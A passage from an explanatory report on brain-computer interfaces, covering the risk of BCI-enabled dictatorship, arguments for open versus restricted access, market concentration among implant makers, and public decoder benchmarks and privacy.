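5. If countries can fall into this kind of dictatorship but never leave it, eventually all of them will be in it.

The last step holds only if BCIs make it impossible for a dictatorship to become a democracy. Suppose, for illustration, that each democracy has a 0.5% chance of collapsing in any year and each dictatorship has a 0.5% chance of becoming a democracy. In the long run, about half of all countries will be democracies. If BCIs cut the second chance to 0.05%, the democratic share will fall to about 9%, which is terrible but not permanent for any country. Democracies disappear only if that chance falls to zero, and even then half of them would still exist after about 140 years, long enough for other technologies to change the odds.

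Rafferty also estimated the risk over the next century. He gave a 70% chance that sufficiently advanced BCIs are developed and widely adopted, 30% that some countries use them to control their populations, 5% that this kind of rule spreads worldwide, 90% that it reaches everyone and 90% that it lasts. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.85%. He called the estimates conservative, and a second set gave 5.4%. The estimates are guesses, and they are not in the journal article. AE Studio cites the argument as showing that some regime will almost certainly use BCIs this way once they are widespread, which is well above the 30% chance Rafferty gave, or the 70% in his second set.

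The second step is the most doubtful. The regime would need devices that reliably read political attitudes and steer emotions in millions of people, most of whom would try to resist. The best evidence that this might work comes from medicine. *Nita Farahany on the neurotechnology already being used to convict criminals* describes a woman with severe depression whose doctors traced the brain activity that accompanied her worst symptoms and implanted a device to interrupt it. She recovered a normal range of emotions. But unlike a dissident, who would have every reason to mislead the regime, she wanted the treatment to work and had good reason to tell her doctors how she felt. The regime would also need loyal officials to run the system, and anyone who could adjust their loyalty could turn them against the dictator.

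If BCIs could read intentions this well, free countries could also use them, for instance to check that generals were not planning a coup or that a rival was keeping to a treaty, though they would give up some freedom by doing so. A more modest version of Rafferty's argument is easier to accept. Secret police could use even an unreliable device to frighten people and find some dissenters, and a dictatorship that might have lasted 30 years could last 60.

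Openness helps such a regime somewhat, because a state can download a published decoder as easily as a hospital can. Rafferty points out that governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling materials such as enriched uranium, whereas BCIs need no rare material. Stopping their spread would require restricting knowledge, which is extremely difficult for a consumer product that other countries can buy and take apart. He also notes that the US military and the Chinese government already fund BCI research. Secrecy would therefore delay a large state less than a small one with few engineers.

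Openness helps a regime's opponents mainly before the regime takes control. If a company holds the recordings of ten million people and can update all their devices remotely, a new dictator only has to seize that company. If the signals stay on each user's own device and the user has to approve every update, the dictator can seize much less. A closed device can also be designed this way, but outsiders would find it harder to check. None of this helps much once the police can force people to wear a device the state chooses.

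*Mind Control* (Meier, 2025) gives a historical reason to take state misuse seriously. In 1953 the CIA began MKUltra, a programme to extract confessions and control behaviour. According to the Harvard Gazette, experimenters played recordings on a loop to people in drug-induced sleep, and gave others strong electric shocks several times a day for weeks. Some lost important memories or the ability to walk unaided. Meier concludes that BCIs could achieve some of the programme's original goals.

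He nevertheless supports BCI development in the United States, partly to stay ahead of its adversaries. But the history he recounts shows that fear of a rival's mind control can lead a democracy to attempt its own, as when the CIA started MKUltra in response to allegations that communist governments had brainwashed American prisoners. A country may still need to understand the technology to defend against it, but it could do that research under rules that forbid experiments without consent.

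### The case for restricting access

The best argument for restriction is that nobody can withdraw a published method for changing someone's mood, whereas a maker can fix a faulty implant or block a stolen login. If misuse could cause very great harm, even a small chance of it is reason to release the most dangerous knowledge to vetted clinicians and researchers first, and to widen access only when safeguards exist. Patients could still get treatment in the meantime.

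Rafferty considers going further, with national bans on BCIs for healthy people or an international treaty like the ones on landmines and chemical weapons. He doubts laws would last, because governments often drop inconvenient protections in a crisis, and he thinks stigma against non-medical devices might work better. He also considers encouraging good wearable devices that only read signals, so that fewer people want implants, but admits this could backfire by making people want something more powerful.

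Restriction works only if the dangerous knowledge is scarce, and much of it is already in medical journals. Restriction also harms patients, because researchers who can't read each other's methods will probably take longer to reduce the burden of paralysis, which AE Studio estimates costs Americans $40 billion a year. The case for restriction is therefore stronger for some kinds of information than others. Secret police would have much more use for tested settings that make a person passive or afraid than for a drawing of a connector, but psychiatrists need the same settings to avoid causing those effects.

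Banning particular uses seems more practical than banning knowledge. A school can't easily hide that its pupils are wearing EEG headbands, and a court can refuse evidence from an EEG interrogation. These bans would do little against a dictatorship, but they could keep compulsory brain monitoring from becoming normal in a free country.

Rafferty suggests that outsiders could free a captive population by hacking its implants or disabling them with an electromagnetic pulse. Both methods conflict with patient safety. Criminals could exploit the same security flaws as liberators, and a pulse would also disable the implants of patients who need stimulation to move. If open review made implants more secure for patients, a dictator who copied them would also have implants that were harder for outsiders to hack.

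### Three actors or fifty

Advocates of restriction can also argue from probability. Suppose each actor with the technology has a 2% chance of misusing it, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* actors misuses it is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. This is about 6% for three actors and 64% for fifty.

The sum treats every misuse as equally bad. If the actors divide all users equally and can harm only their own, the picture changes:

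| | One actor | Three actors | Fifty actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one misuse | 2% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Share of users each actor controls | 100% | 33.3% | 2% |
| Average share of users harmed | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that every user is harmed | 2% | 0.0008% | practically zero |

Having fifty actors instead of one makes misuse likely rather than unlikely, but it then usually affects one user in fifty rather than everyone. The average number of people harmed is the same, so the choice depends on whether harming everyone at once is worse than harming the same number of people in separate incidents. It probably is, because people outside a bad actor's control can expose it, take in its victims and offer an alternative.

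However, if any single actor can harm everybody, the 64% figure is the one to worry about. Someone who used published firmware to build an attack on a widely used implant could hurt people who had never dealt with them. Fifty makers who can each harm only their own users are therefore much less worrying than fifty groups that can each attack the same device.

The actors may not be independent either. Suppose half of each actor's 2% chance of misuse comes from a common cause, such as an order from a government with power over all fifty. The chance of at least one misuse falls to about 40%, but there is now a 1% chance that all fifty misuse the technology together. Having many companies gives less protection when one state can command them all, or when they all install the same compromised update.

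The calculation also assumes that openness leaves each actor's 2% chance of misuse unchanged. Audits and verification might deter some misuse and catch the rest sooner. If they halved each actor's chance to 1%, the chance of misuse by at least one of fifty actors would be 39.5%. To match the 6% for three actors, they would have to cut each actor's chance to about 0.12%, which is a lot to expect of auditors. They would more plausibly help by limiting the damage, since users who discover misuse quickly can disconnect, provided that their health doesn't depend on the device.

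### Who could have the final say

Companies have the engineers, and they are responsible when a device fails. Neuralink, for example, repaired Noland Arbaugh's cursor control. *Tech oligarchs on the brain* objects that company control can amount to control by one very rich person, and points to Elon Musk's Neuralink, Sam Altman's Merge Labs and Synchron, which Jeff Bezos partly owns. The editorial warns of a repeat of social media, whose owners gained political influence from the data they collected. Companies can reply that customers may leave, patients may sue and regulators may inspect them. This reply is fair for a headset but weak for an implant that only its maker can update. Farahany is nevertheless more worried about consumer devices, because regulators watch implants closely and hardly watch headsets.

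States can make rules that bind every company, and they can pay for device support when a manufacturer closes. But MKUltra and the EEG interrogations are clear reasons to distrust state control. Citizens also can't change governments as easily as they can change headsets, and a government can use force. Still, a state can regulate BCIs without seeing anyone's neural data. An agency can test firmware without holding the key that installs it, and a court can require a warrant before police get a recording. These limits protect people only while the courts are independent, which is a good reason never to build a central store of recordings.

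Professional bodies are a third possibility. The Open Knowledge Foundation governance panel, which included speakers from IEEE Brain and the BCI Society, considered ways of governing neurotechnology beyond regulation. Surgeons can refuse to implant a device they think unsafe, and engineers can set standards that no single company would write. But scientists also took part in the Cold War experiments, and device makers fund many of today's experts. A profession can reduce these problems by publishing conflicts of interest, giving patients seats on its committees and expelling members who take part in abuse, but it would still have little influence over headsets sold online.

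Groups of users know best what goes wrong in daily life, and they don't profit from keeping people dependent. They could run an open-source project, or hold their recordings jointly and bargain over who may use them. Critics usually object that these groups lack expertise and that a few active members end up speaking for everyone, which matters especially when some users can't communicate without the device. But groups can hire experts, and members can vote by whatever means they already use to communicate. A group of 20 trial participants could hardly maintain firmware for 15 years, but it could insist on a support plan before anyone had surgery.

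The user has the strongest moral claim to control the device, because it is their brain. But few people can audit a decoder, and an employer or relative may put pressure on the user. Farahany adds that if someone hacked a stimulating implant, it might be impossible for the user or anyone else to tell whether a change in behaviour came from the user's own will. Users can't deal with that alone, but they can have a veto while others do the technical work. They could see their own data, refuse to share it, turn off the wireless link and reject an update that changed how the device affects them. Users whose symptoms return when stimulation stops would also need to be able to restore the last version that worked.

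## Market records: how concentrated the field is

Users can refuse a maker's terms more easily when they have other makers to turn to. Judging by the money companies have raised, the field of implanted BCI developers has become less concentrated since mid-2025. The market for established brain stimulators is much more concentrated. For neural recordings, the degree of concentration depends on whether one counts hours or people.

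Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. If three companies have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000, and *n* companies of equal size score 10,000/*n*. A merger between two companies raises the index by twice the product of their shares, so if the two smaller companies in this example merged, it would rise by 1,200 to 5,000.

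Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800, although the companies can try to prove otherwise.

### Money raised for implants

Too few people have bought an implanted BCI for shares of sales to be a useful measure of concentration. Funding is a better guide because it shows who can pay for trials. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) lists $4.32 billion raised by 31 companies that make implants or closely related devices. PL Neuro isn't entirely disinterested. Its *Neuro Atlas* discloses that Protocol Labs, the technology company behind PL Neuro, holds or may hold stakes in companies the atlas features.

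| Company | Where the device works | Stage in late 2026 | Funding | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | inside the cortex | starting a pivotal trial | $1,245m | 28.8% | 830 |
| Science Corporation | in the eye | on sale in Germany | $703m | 16.3% | 265 |
| Precision Neuroscience | on the brain's surface | US clearance for temporary use | $405m | 9.4% | 88 |
| Synchron | in a blood vessel | early trials | $325m | 7.5% | 57 |
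| Merge Labs | undecided | research | $252m | 5.8% | 34 |
| Neuracle | on the membrane over the brain | approved in China | $127m | 2.9% | 9 |
| StairMed | inside the cortex | early trials | $121m | 2.8% | 8 |
| NeuroXess | on the brain's surface | early trials | $120m | 2.8% | 8 |
| Paradromics | inside the cortex | early trials | $85m | 2.0% | 4 |
| 22 others | various | various | $937m | 21.7% | about 35 |

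The squares add up to about 1,340, which is below the US threshold. A merger between Neuralink and Precision would add about 540 points and raise the index above that threshold. The result also depends on how the market is defined. A patient in Texas can't get a Chinese implant that the FDA hasn't approved, and the index for American companies alone is above 2,000.

The funding figures are incomplete. PL Neuro leaves out about $210 million that StairMed reportedly raised in late 2026, because it could not establish what the sum covered. Including that money would put StairMed slightly ahead of Synchron in funding. Blackrock Neurotech, whose Utah array many academic trials have used, is not among the 18 companies with the most recorded funding. Yet Tether, a cryptocurrency company, announced a $200 million investment in 2024 that made it Blackrock's majority owner.

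The companies also differ in how close they are to selling a product. In November 2026 the FDA allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the kind of study that can support an application for approval. Neuralink says this is the first such trial of an implantable BCI in the United States (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). The implant remains investigational, and Neuralink did not announce how many people would take part or when the trial would end.

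Science Corporation's PRIMA implant restores some vision to people with age-related macular degeneration. Technopolis News' *Science Corporation valued at $3.5B after $400M round* (2026) reports that the implant is already available in Germany. Science bought the device in 2024 from Pixium Vision, a French company that had run out of money. Science hopes to reach American patients through an FDA exemption for rare conditions, and has argued that the advanced form of the disease is rare enough when it affects both eyes.

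Precision's film of 1,024 electrodes rests on the brain's surface. *'The brain can recover'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the FDA cleared it in 2025 for up to 30 days of use, so surgeons can use it for temporary recordings but not as a permanent implant. Paradromics and Synchron are at an earlier stage. *The State of NeuroTech 2026* (Sychikova and Didur, 2026) reports that surgeons in Michigan performed the first permanent implantation of Paradromics' wireless device in June, and that Synchron has registered its current programme as an early-feasibility study.

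### Why counting patients misleads

Counting the people who have each device seems more natural than counting dollars, but the numbers are tiny. *Clinical Translation of Brain-Computer Interface in China* (Chen, Qing and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found only 67 people with implants in trials worldwide between 1998 and 2023. Neuralink now reports more than 30 participants. Chen and colleagues list 36 for Neuracle, 30 for NeuCyber, three each for StairMed and NeuraCom, and two for NeuroXess.

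For these six makers, the HHI is about 2,900, well above the US threshold. If another company ran a single trial with 32 people, the index would fall to about 2,200, even though nobody would have bought a device or switched supplier. Counting the 70 patients in whom surgeons have temporarily used Precision's film would make Precision the largest maker.

For now, the number of patients in a company's trials is a better measure of its experience than of its market power, mainly because people in trials are not customers. The trial plan sets their number, and they usually join whichever trial is open near them rather than comparing products. Tu (2026) adds in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* that published patient groups are small and sometimes overlap, so adding them up can count the same person twice.

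### Owners with other businesses

Several of these companies have owners who also run AI or advertising businesses. Besides Neuralink, Elon Musk controls an AI developer and X, a social network that sells advertising. Sam Altman of Merge Labs also runs OpenAI, and Synchron's part-owner Jeff Bezos founded Amazon, which has large advertising and AI businesses. *Neuralink估值突破420亿美元大关！全球资本对BCI融资热情高涨，产业高成长* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese brokerage note, lists Alibaba, Tencent, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies entering the field.

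An AI company has its own reason to want neural recordings. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, by Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a speech model to match brain scans. The model then needed less data and generalised better. If such results hold up, recordings could become valuable for training ordinary AI systems, and someone who owns both an AI company and a brain-computer interface company could profit from them in both businesses. This is a possible motive to collect more data than a device needs, but not evidence that any of these owners has done so.

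The companies also share investors. The Ackman Oxman Institute, a brain research centre founded by the investor Bill Ackman and the designer Neri Oxman, has backed both Precision and Science. ARK Invest has stakes in Precision and Neuralink. The HHI is calculated as if all three companies were independent, even though an investor in two rivals has less reason to want a price war between them.

These links are probably too weak to matter much yet. Ackman's company and the institute together invested $42.5 million in Precision, roughly 4% of its reported value of just over $1 billion. A stake that size would not give them control of the company, but they might have more influence than an ordinary shareholder with the same stake because they helped lead the round.

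### China's trials and the approval of NEO

On 13 March 2026, China's medical device regulator approved NEO, an implant that Neuracle developed with Tsinghua University. Its electrodes lie on the membrane that covers the brain. When a person with a spinal cord injury in the neck tries to grasp something, the system detects the attempt and an air-powered glove closes the hand.

Chu, in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, calls NEO the world's first invasive BCI to win approval for clinical use. Chen and colleagues call it the first approved "semi-invasive" BCI, because its electrodes do not enter the brain. Neuracle tested NEO in four people and then in 32 more at 11 hospitals. If the market included only approved implants of this kind, Neuracle would have a monopoly, with an HHI of 10,000, but it has raised only about a tenth as much money as Neuralink.

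Chen and colleagues surveyed the whole Chinese field as of June 2026 and found 134 trials in the country's clinical trial registry, 26 smaller studies that doctors or researchers had started themselves, and five approved products. Researchers had registered five of the trials by the end of 2019, then 28 in 2025 and 40 in the first half of 2026. Guangdong, Shanghai and Jiangsu account for just over half of the total.

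Most of this activity doesn't involve surgery. Of the 134 trials, 106 use wearable or other external sensors. Only four place electrodes inside the brain, and one places them in a blood vessel. The other 23 adjust stimulation in response to the patient's signals or behaviour. Across all 134 trials, 87 are about recovery from stroke.

However, the registry is a poor guide to implants. Chen and colleagues found no semi-invasive trials in it, although the 32-person trial of NEO, a semi-invasive implant, led to the most important approval in their survey. Their count of 134 therefore shows how active Chinese researchers are, but not which companies are closest to selling an implant.

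The five approved products come from five different companies:

- Neuracle's NEO implant, approved in 2026
- Rishena's adaptive deep brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease, approved in 2025
- Yunnao Medical's EEG system for stroke rehabilitation, approved in 2025
- Siyi Intelligence's EEG system with a soft robotic hand, approved in 2023
- Haitian Intelligence's EEG system for stroke rehabilitation, approved in 2019

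Funding is also spread fairly evenly among the leading Chinese companies. Eight of the 18 best-funded companies in PL Neuro's index are Chinese, and together they have raised about $820 million. The top five Chinese companies have each raised between $118 million and $127 million, so China has no equivalent of Neuralink.

### What the two governments do

The Chinese state supports the field at almost every stage. Chen and colleagues describe national research funding, faster review of innovative devices, and public institutes that develop implants alongside companies. NeuCyber's device, for example, came out of work with the Chinese Institute for Brain Research. According to the brokerage note, the national venture fund has made BCIs one of its seven priority areas, and Beijing has set aside 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) for direct investment in them. That is more than PL Neuro records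 for any single Chinese company.

This support has helped to create several competitors rather than one champion, which is good for prices and the variety of devices. Having several companies does less to disperse power over users, because one government can still give orders to all of them. Public insurers could also decide which makers survive, because approved products do not yet have broad coverage and a company that won it would have a large advantage.

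The US government owns less and relies more on private money. Its strongest power is the FDA's control over trials and sales, which affects foreign companies as well as American ones. The government also funds research that companies later use. Hanley and colleagues note that agencies such as the National Institutes of Health funded many of the public datasets that developers now use to train brain models.

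Some federal money goes to the companies themselves. Paradromics reports raising $180 million, including federal funding. That is about twice the $85 million in private rounds that PL Neuro counts. A rule requiring publicly funded companies to publish their interfaces could therefore affect Paradromics, but it would have less effect on a company like Merge Labs, which raised $252 million in its first recorded round.

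### Stimulators, wearables and patents

The market for deep brain stimulators is older and more concentrated. Medtronic, Abbott and Boston Scientific are the main suppliers in the United States. For a given number of companies, the HHI is lowest when they are all the same size, so we can calculate a minimum without knowing their exact shares. If the three had the whole market, the index would be at least 3,333. If they had only three quarters of it, the index would be at least 1,875, still above the threshold.

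New makers besides Rishena are appearing in China. GenLight MedTech has implanted its epilepsy stimulator in more than 100 patients and is seeking approval. SceneRay is adding adaptive features to a stimulator for obsessive-compulsive disorder and opioid addiction. These companies may eventually compete with the three American suppliers, but American patients can't choose their devices until the FDA approves them.

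How concentrated the wearables market appears depends on what counts as a BCI. Meta now sells its muscle-reading wristband with a pair of display glasses. Under guidance that China's regulator issued on 30 June 2026, a medical BCI must read signals from the brain or spinal cord, decode them in real time and use them to help with an impaired function. Neither the wristband nor a meditation headset meets this definition. Hanley and colleagues use a broader definition of brain data that includes the wristband's signals.

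The broader definition seems better for questions about privacy and power, because a company can learn about a person's intentions from sensors on the wrist as well as the scalp. By that definition, Meta could quickly become the largest maker, because it can include a sensor with a product people want for other reasons, while a start-up has to persuade them to buy a headset. Apple could do the same as Meta. Hanley and colleagues report that Apple patented earbuds with EEG sensors in 2023, although it has not announced plans to sell them.

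Apple's patent also shows why patent counts are a poor measure of concentration. A company can hold a patent for years without making anything, and one patent that every rival needs matters more than a hundred they can design around. The Utah array is a reason not to overrate patents in general. Its basic US patent, granted in 1993, expired long ago, but Blackrock remained an important supplier because researchers trusted a device with years of results in people.

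### Who has the recordings

Neuralink probably has the largest private collection of recordings from inside the human brain. *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that the company collected more than 50,000 hours from trial participants in just over two years. Much of this data had no detailed labels and went unused for a long time. By comparison, *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) describes an academic model trained on 2,000 hours of recordings pooled from more than 30 monkeys and humans.

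Precision has recorded far fewer hours than Neuralink, but from more people. Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026) describes a dataset of more than 180 hours from 70 patients at 12 medical centres, an average of about two and a half hours per patient, compared with well over a thousand for each Neuralink participant. Precision's co-founder Benjamin Rapoport, who also co-founded Neuralink, argues that an interface for the whole brain depends more on data than on hardware. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his company's data may well be better for learning how brains differ, while Neuralink's should be better for learning how one person's signals change over months.

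Neuralink may also have a rival with a similar amount of data. Chen and colleagues report more than 55,000 hours of safe operation for NeuCyber's device. NeuCyber may not have saved everything the device recorded, but if it kept most of the data, its collection would be as large as Neuralink's.

EEG data is much more open. Hanley and colleagues call public datasets the bedrock of brain foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. One hospital's public collection contains recordings from more than 14,000 patients. BrainWave, a model trained partly on that collection, used over 40,000 hours of EEG and implant recordings in total. The HHI isn't suited to public data because one group's copy doesn't reduce what others can use.

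This balance could change as companies gather more data from their own customers. Hanley and colleagues say that consumer devices already record from millions of people a day. Some makers have mentioned open-source brain models as well as proprietary ones, but a company can release an open model without releasing its data.

A rich company can build a useful dataset without millions of customers. Meta trained Brain2Qwerty v2, which turns brain activity into text, on about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers. Each typed for 10 hours in a machine that measures the brain's magnetic fields. Those 90 hours of carefully planned recording may be more useful for this task than thousands of hours of unstructured recording, so the largest dataset won't necessarily produce the best decoder.

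### Will a few companies dominate?

Some investors seem to expect Neuralink to win. Its shares traded privately in 2026 at prices that valued the company at $29 billion to $42 billion, up from $9 billion at its 2025 funding round. Investors valued Science at $3.5 billion and Precision at just over $1 billion. An HHI based on these three companies' valuations, using the highest figure for Neuralink, would be about 8,200.

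Neuralink's $42 billion valuation reflects investors' hopes for the company more than its present market power. 凤凰网科技's *马斯克旗下脑机接口公司Neuralink估值增长四倍，达420亿美元* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, explains that the prices are estimates based on demand for shares sold by employees and early investors. It adds that buyers have become more willing to pay extra for any Musk company since SpaceX went public. Part of the valuation may therefore have little to do with brain implants.

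Musk's forecasts are another reason for caution. According to Basenor's *Neuralink in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, he said in mid-2024 that more than 1,000 implants were achievable in 2026. By November 2026, Neuralink had reported just over 30 participants.

Funding has become less concentrated. In June 2025, just after its latest recorded round, Neuralink had raised roughly 60% of the money that PL Neuro records for these companies up to that date, and the HHI was above 3,300. By November 2026, Neuralink's share had fallen to 29% and the HHI to about 1,340. Science alone raised $630 million in 2026. The list contains only companies that PL Neuro selected recently, so it may leave out earlier rivals that failed, which would exaggerate the fall in concentration. A single new round for Neuralink could reverse much of that fall.

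New companies are still entering the field. At least 11 of the 18 best-funded companies started in 2021 or later, and one of them, Active Technology in China, raised $118 million in its first year. Alexander's *Next wave of BCI firms builds on pioneers to tackle challenges* describes younger companies that are trying new materials and addressing problems that earlier companies ran into. Rotem Kopel, who runs one of these younger companies, Ability Neurotech, sees advantages in following closely behind Neuralink.

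Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that the leading companies are moving from small feasibility studies to pivotal trials, so the next few years will be a harder test. Sixteen of the 18 best-funded companies have already raised more than $54 million, the average development cost for a high-risk device. But BCIs may well cost more than average, and the companies have already spent much of that money, so some will probably fail or sell to a larger one. Even so, enough of them are well funded that a market with only two or three makers is far from inevitable.

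## Controlled tests of shared data and device security

Several companies can now pay for trials, but their funding doesn't show whose decoders work best or whose devices are safest. Public benchmarks give some evidence about decoders. The organisers publish brain recordings with the correct answers, withhold the answers to a separate test set, and score every entry the same way. Since every team works with the same recordings, a better score can't come from better electrodes or an easier participant. The test set shows whether a decoder works on recordings it wasn't trained on.

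### Predicting unseen neurons

The Neural Latents Benchmark tests how well a model captures the joint activity of a group of neurons. Pei, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Latents Benchmark '21*, assembled four main sets of recordings from monkeys. In one, a monkey reached around virtual barriers while electrodes recorded 182 neurons. Entrants see some of the neurons in the test recordings and have to predict the firing of the rest. The score, in bits per spike, is

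(log *L*<sub>model</sub> − log *L*<sub>average</sub>) / (*n* log 2)

where *L*<sub>model</sub> is the probability that the entrant's predictions give to the hidden activity, *L*<sub>average</sub> is its probability if each neuron always fired at its average rate, and *n* is the number of hidden spikes. A model that does no better than the average scores zero. On the barrier task, simply smoothing the spikes over time scored 0.211. The best of the organisers' five baselines, AutoLFADS, scored 0.346, which means that it made the hidden activity about 27% more probable per spike.

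AE Studio won the first phase of the competition, which ended in January 2022, and reports that it came first in every category and spent the prize money on sponsoring a second phase. Neural Latents Benchmark's *Challenge Guidelines* required winners to open-source their code before they received any money. Purdue University's *Group places first in Neural Latents Benchmark competition* (2022) announced a win for three Purdue researchers that July. Meghanath, Jimenez and Makin (2023) later reported in *Inferring Population Dynamics in Macaque Cortex* that their best single model scored 0.376 on the barrier task, compared with 0.336 for the leaderboard's version of AutoLFADS. They combined two general-purpose types of neural network instead of designing one for neuroscience.

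These results suggest that public recordings let capable outsiders enter the field, since a software consultancy would have struggled to collect such data itself. However, a better score doesn't guarantee a better BCI. Pei and colleagues found that smoothing AutoLFADS's output lowered its score but improved predictions of the monkey's hand movements. Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, add that good prediction is only a proxy for having found the brain's true dynamics.

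A benchmark also needs someone to keep running it. The Neural Latents Benchmark stopped taking submissions in January 2026 because the organisers could no longer host the challenge. They published the hidden test data so that people could score their own models, and warned that this makes it easier to tune a model to that data.

### Turning attempted speech into text

Speech decoders are scored by a more intuitive measure, the word error rate. It is (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*, where *S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number of missing words, *I* the number of extra words and *N* the number of words the person meant to say. If someone attempts "please bring me some cold water" and the decoder produces "please bring some old water now", it has dropped "me", replaced "cold" with "old" and added "now". That is three errors in six words, or 50%. All errors count equally, so dropping "not"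 from "do not call her" is one error, the same as dropping "please" from a request.

The Brain-to-Text '24 competition used recordings from T12, a participant with ALS who attempted to say sentences shown on a screen. According to *LightBeam* (2026), the organisers released 8,800 sentences for training and 880 for validation, and withheld the text of another 1,200. *Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24* (Willett, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported an error rate of 9.7% for the organisers' baseline and 5.8% for the winner.

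More than half of that improvement came from combining decoders. The winning team's single decoder had an error rate of about 8.1%. The team then trained ten such decoders and used a version of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's closed language model, to merge their outputs into one sentence. The third-placed team had introduced this idea. Open competition spread this good method to other entrants, including the winners, within months, although the best entry depended on a proprietary component.

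Openness helped potential rivals too. The second-placed team included researchers from the Chinese Institute for Brain Research, which worked on NeuCyber's implant.

The 2025 competition used data from T15, the man whose home system the first section described. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes BIT, a model the team entered in the competition. An ensemble of BIT decoders led the public leaderboard with an error rate of 1.76%, compared with 6.67% for the baseline. *MAS-BIT* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which has a different lead author, describes a successor that uses neither an ensemble nor a separate language model to rescore its sentences. The team released the successor's code and weights in November 2026.

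| System | '24 test (T12) | '25 public test (T15) |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 9.7% | 6.7% |
| Winner of the 2024 competition | 5.8% | not entered |
| BIT, one decoder | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| BIT, ensemble | 5.1% | 1.8% |
| MAS-BIT, one model | 6.9% | 3.6% |

The two columns aren't comparable with each other. T12 attempted conversational sentences aloud at about 62 words a minute. T15's sentences came from more varied sources, and he attempted some of them silently, according to *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (2026). He also had twice as many electrodes. Small differences within a column may be due to chance. When the third-placed team in 2024 trained the same baseline program several times from different random starting points, its error rate on their test data ranged from 14.2% to 15.1%.

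BIT and MAS-BIT both process a complete sentence before producing any text, so neither is ready for conversation in this form. Khajehnejad and colleagues argue that speech BCIs should also be judged on delay, calibration time and reliability across sessions. A benchmark of stored recordings can't measure how a user adapts to the decoder's mistakes.

### What sharing the recordings added

Two experiments varied the training data and kept most other things the same. BIT learned general patterns from 98 hours of human recordings and 269 hours of monkey recordings before training on attempted speech. In the version that turns signals directly into text, this pretraining cut the error rate from 16.5% to 15.7% for participant T12 and from 12.2% to 11.1% for participant T15. Most of the gain came from the human recordings, and adding the monkey recordings lowered the error rates by only 0.1 and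 0.3 percentage points.

The MAS-BIT experiment compared separate models for participants T12 and T15 with one model trained on both. The shared model reduced the error rate by about an eighth, from 8.0% to 6.9% for T12 and from 4.1% to 3.6% for T15. Recordings from one other person can therefore help, at least when both people have similar electrodes in similar places. The improvement is useful, but it hardly suggests that a company with good recordings from its own users must pool them to compete.

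The gain was much larger where data were scarce. For imagined speech with a 50-word vocabulary, BIT's general training cut errors by 39–45%. Pooling data therefore looks most valuable for new uses and small groups of patients. This fits the economic argument that a lead in data matters most early on.

MAS-BIT also shows that releasing only part of a system can leave outsiders with a less accurate version. It tried to rebuild BIT's best single decoder from the published files and got an error rate of 7.9% on the '24 test, about a quarter higher than the 6.35% BIT reported. The original decoder used trained components that BIT had not released.

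The rebuilt decoder also needed more than 320 gigabytes of ordinary memory, while MAS-BIT needed 13 to 31 and ran on a laptop with a powerful graphics card. The lower memory requirement may matter as much to a user as another point of accuracy, because a decoder that runs at home doesn't have to send brain recordings to a company's server.

### Comparisons with companies

Only one company result allows a fairly direct comparison. Researchers from Tether Evo, part of the group that owns most of Blackrock, tested a model called BrainWhisperer on T15's public data. Its best error rate was 8.7%, more than twice MAS-BIT's. This shows that an academic team can beat a company's team on shared data, but it is weak evidence of what a company could do with thousands of hours of its own data.

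Meta reports that Brain2Qwerty v2 got 61% of words right on average and 78% for its best participant, compared with 8% for other methods that don't need surgery. The volunteers could move and were typing, so the result isn't comparable to T12's or T15's. Meta also found that accuracy kept improving as it added data, which gives a rich company a reason to keep recording.

Results from recordings made outside the skull need particular care. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) re-examined a published decoder and concluded that it had probably learned partly from how long words lasted. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) describes a comparison in which a version of the same method scored 0.820 with brain recordings and 0.794 with noise. Other researchers could discover this because they could rerun the method, which a customer who sees only a company's accuracy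 figure cannot do.

The organisers of EEG2025, a competition with 1,183 entrants and more than 8,000 submissions, admitted that they had failed to randomise some of the samples. They had to change how they distributed the prizes.

None of these contests tested openness itself. A test would have to give similar teams the same recordings, let half of them share code and ideas, and prevent the other half from sharing. The rapid spread of ensembles in 2024 suggests that the sharing teams would improve faster, but the prize money, the hidden test and better language models also contributed to progress.

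### What recordings reveal

The same methods that help a patient speak can also extract information the patient never meant to share. Hanley and colleagues report that the BrainWave model needed only five examples to learn to detect early Alzheimer's disease, and fewer than ten to distinguish children with ADHD. Hospitals would welcome the ability to detect these conditions, and insurers might too.

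*Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2026) explains why removing names from a dataset isn't enough to protect privacy. A recording of someone imagining a hand movement can also carry information about their identity, tiredness or illness. A trained model may leak information as well. In experiments on other kinds of machine learning, attackers could sometimes tell whether a person's data were used in training, or partly reconstruct the data. Releasing a model's weights while withholding the recordings is safer than releasing both, but the weights may still reveal personal information.

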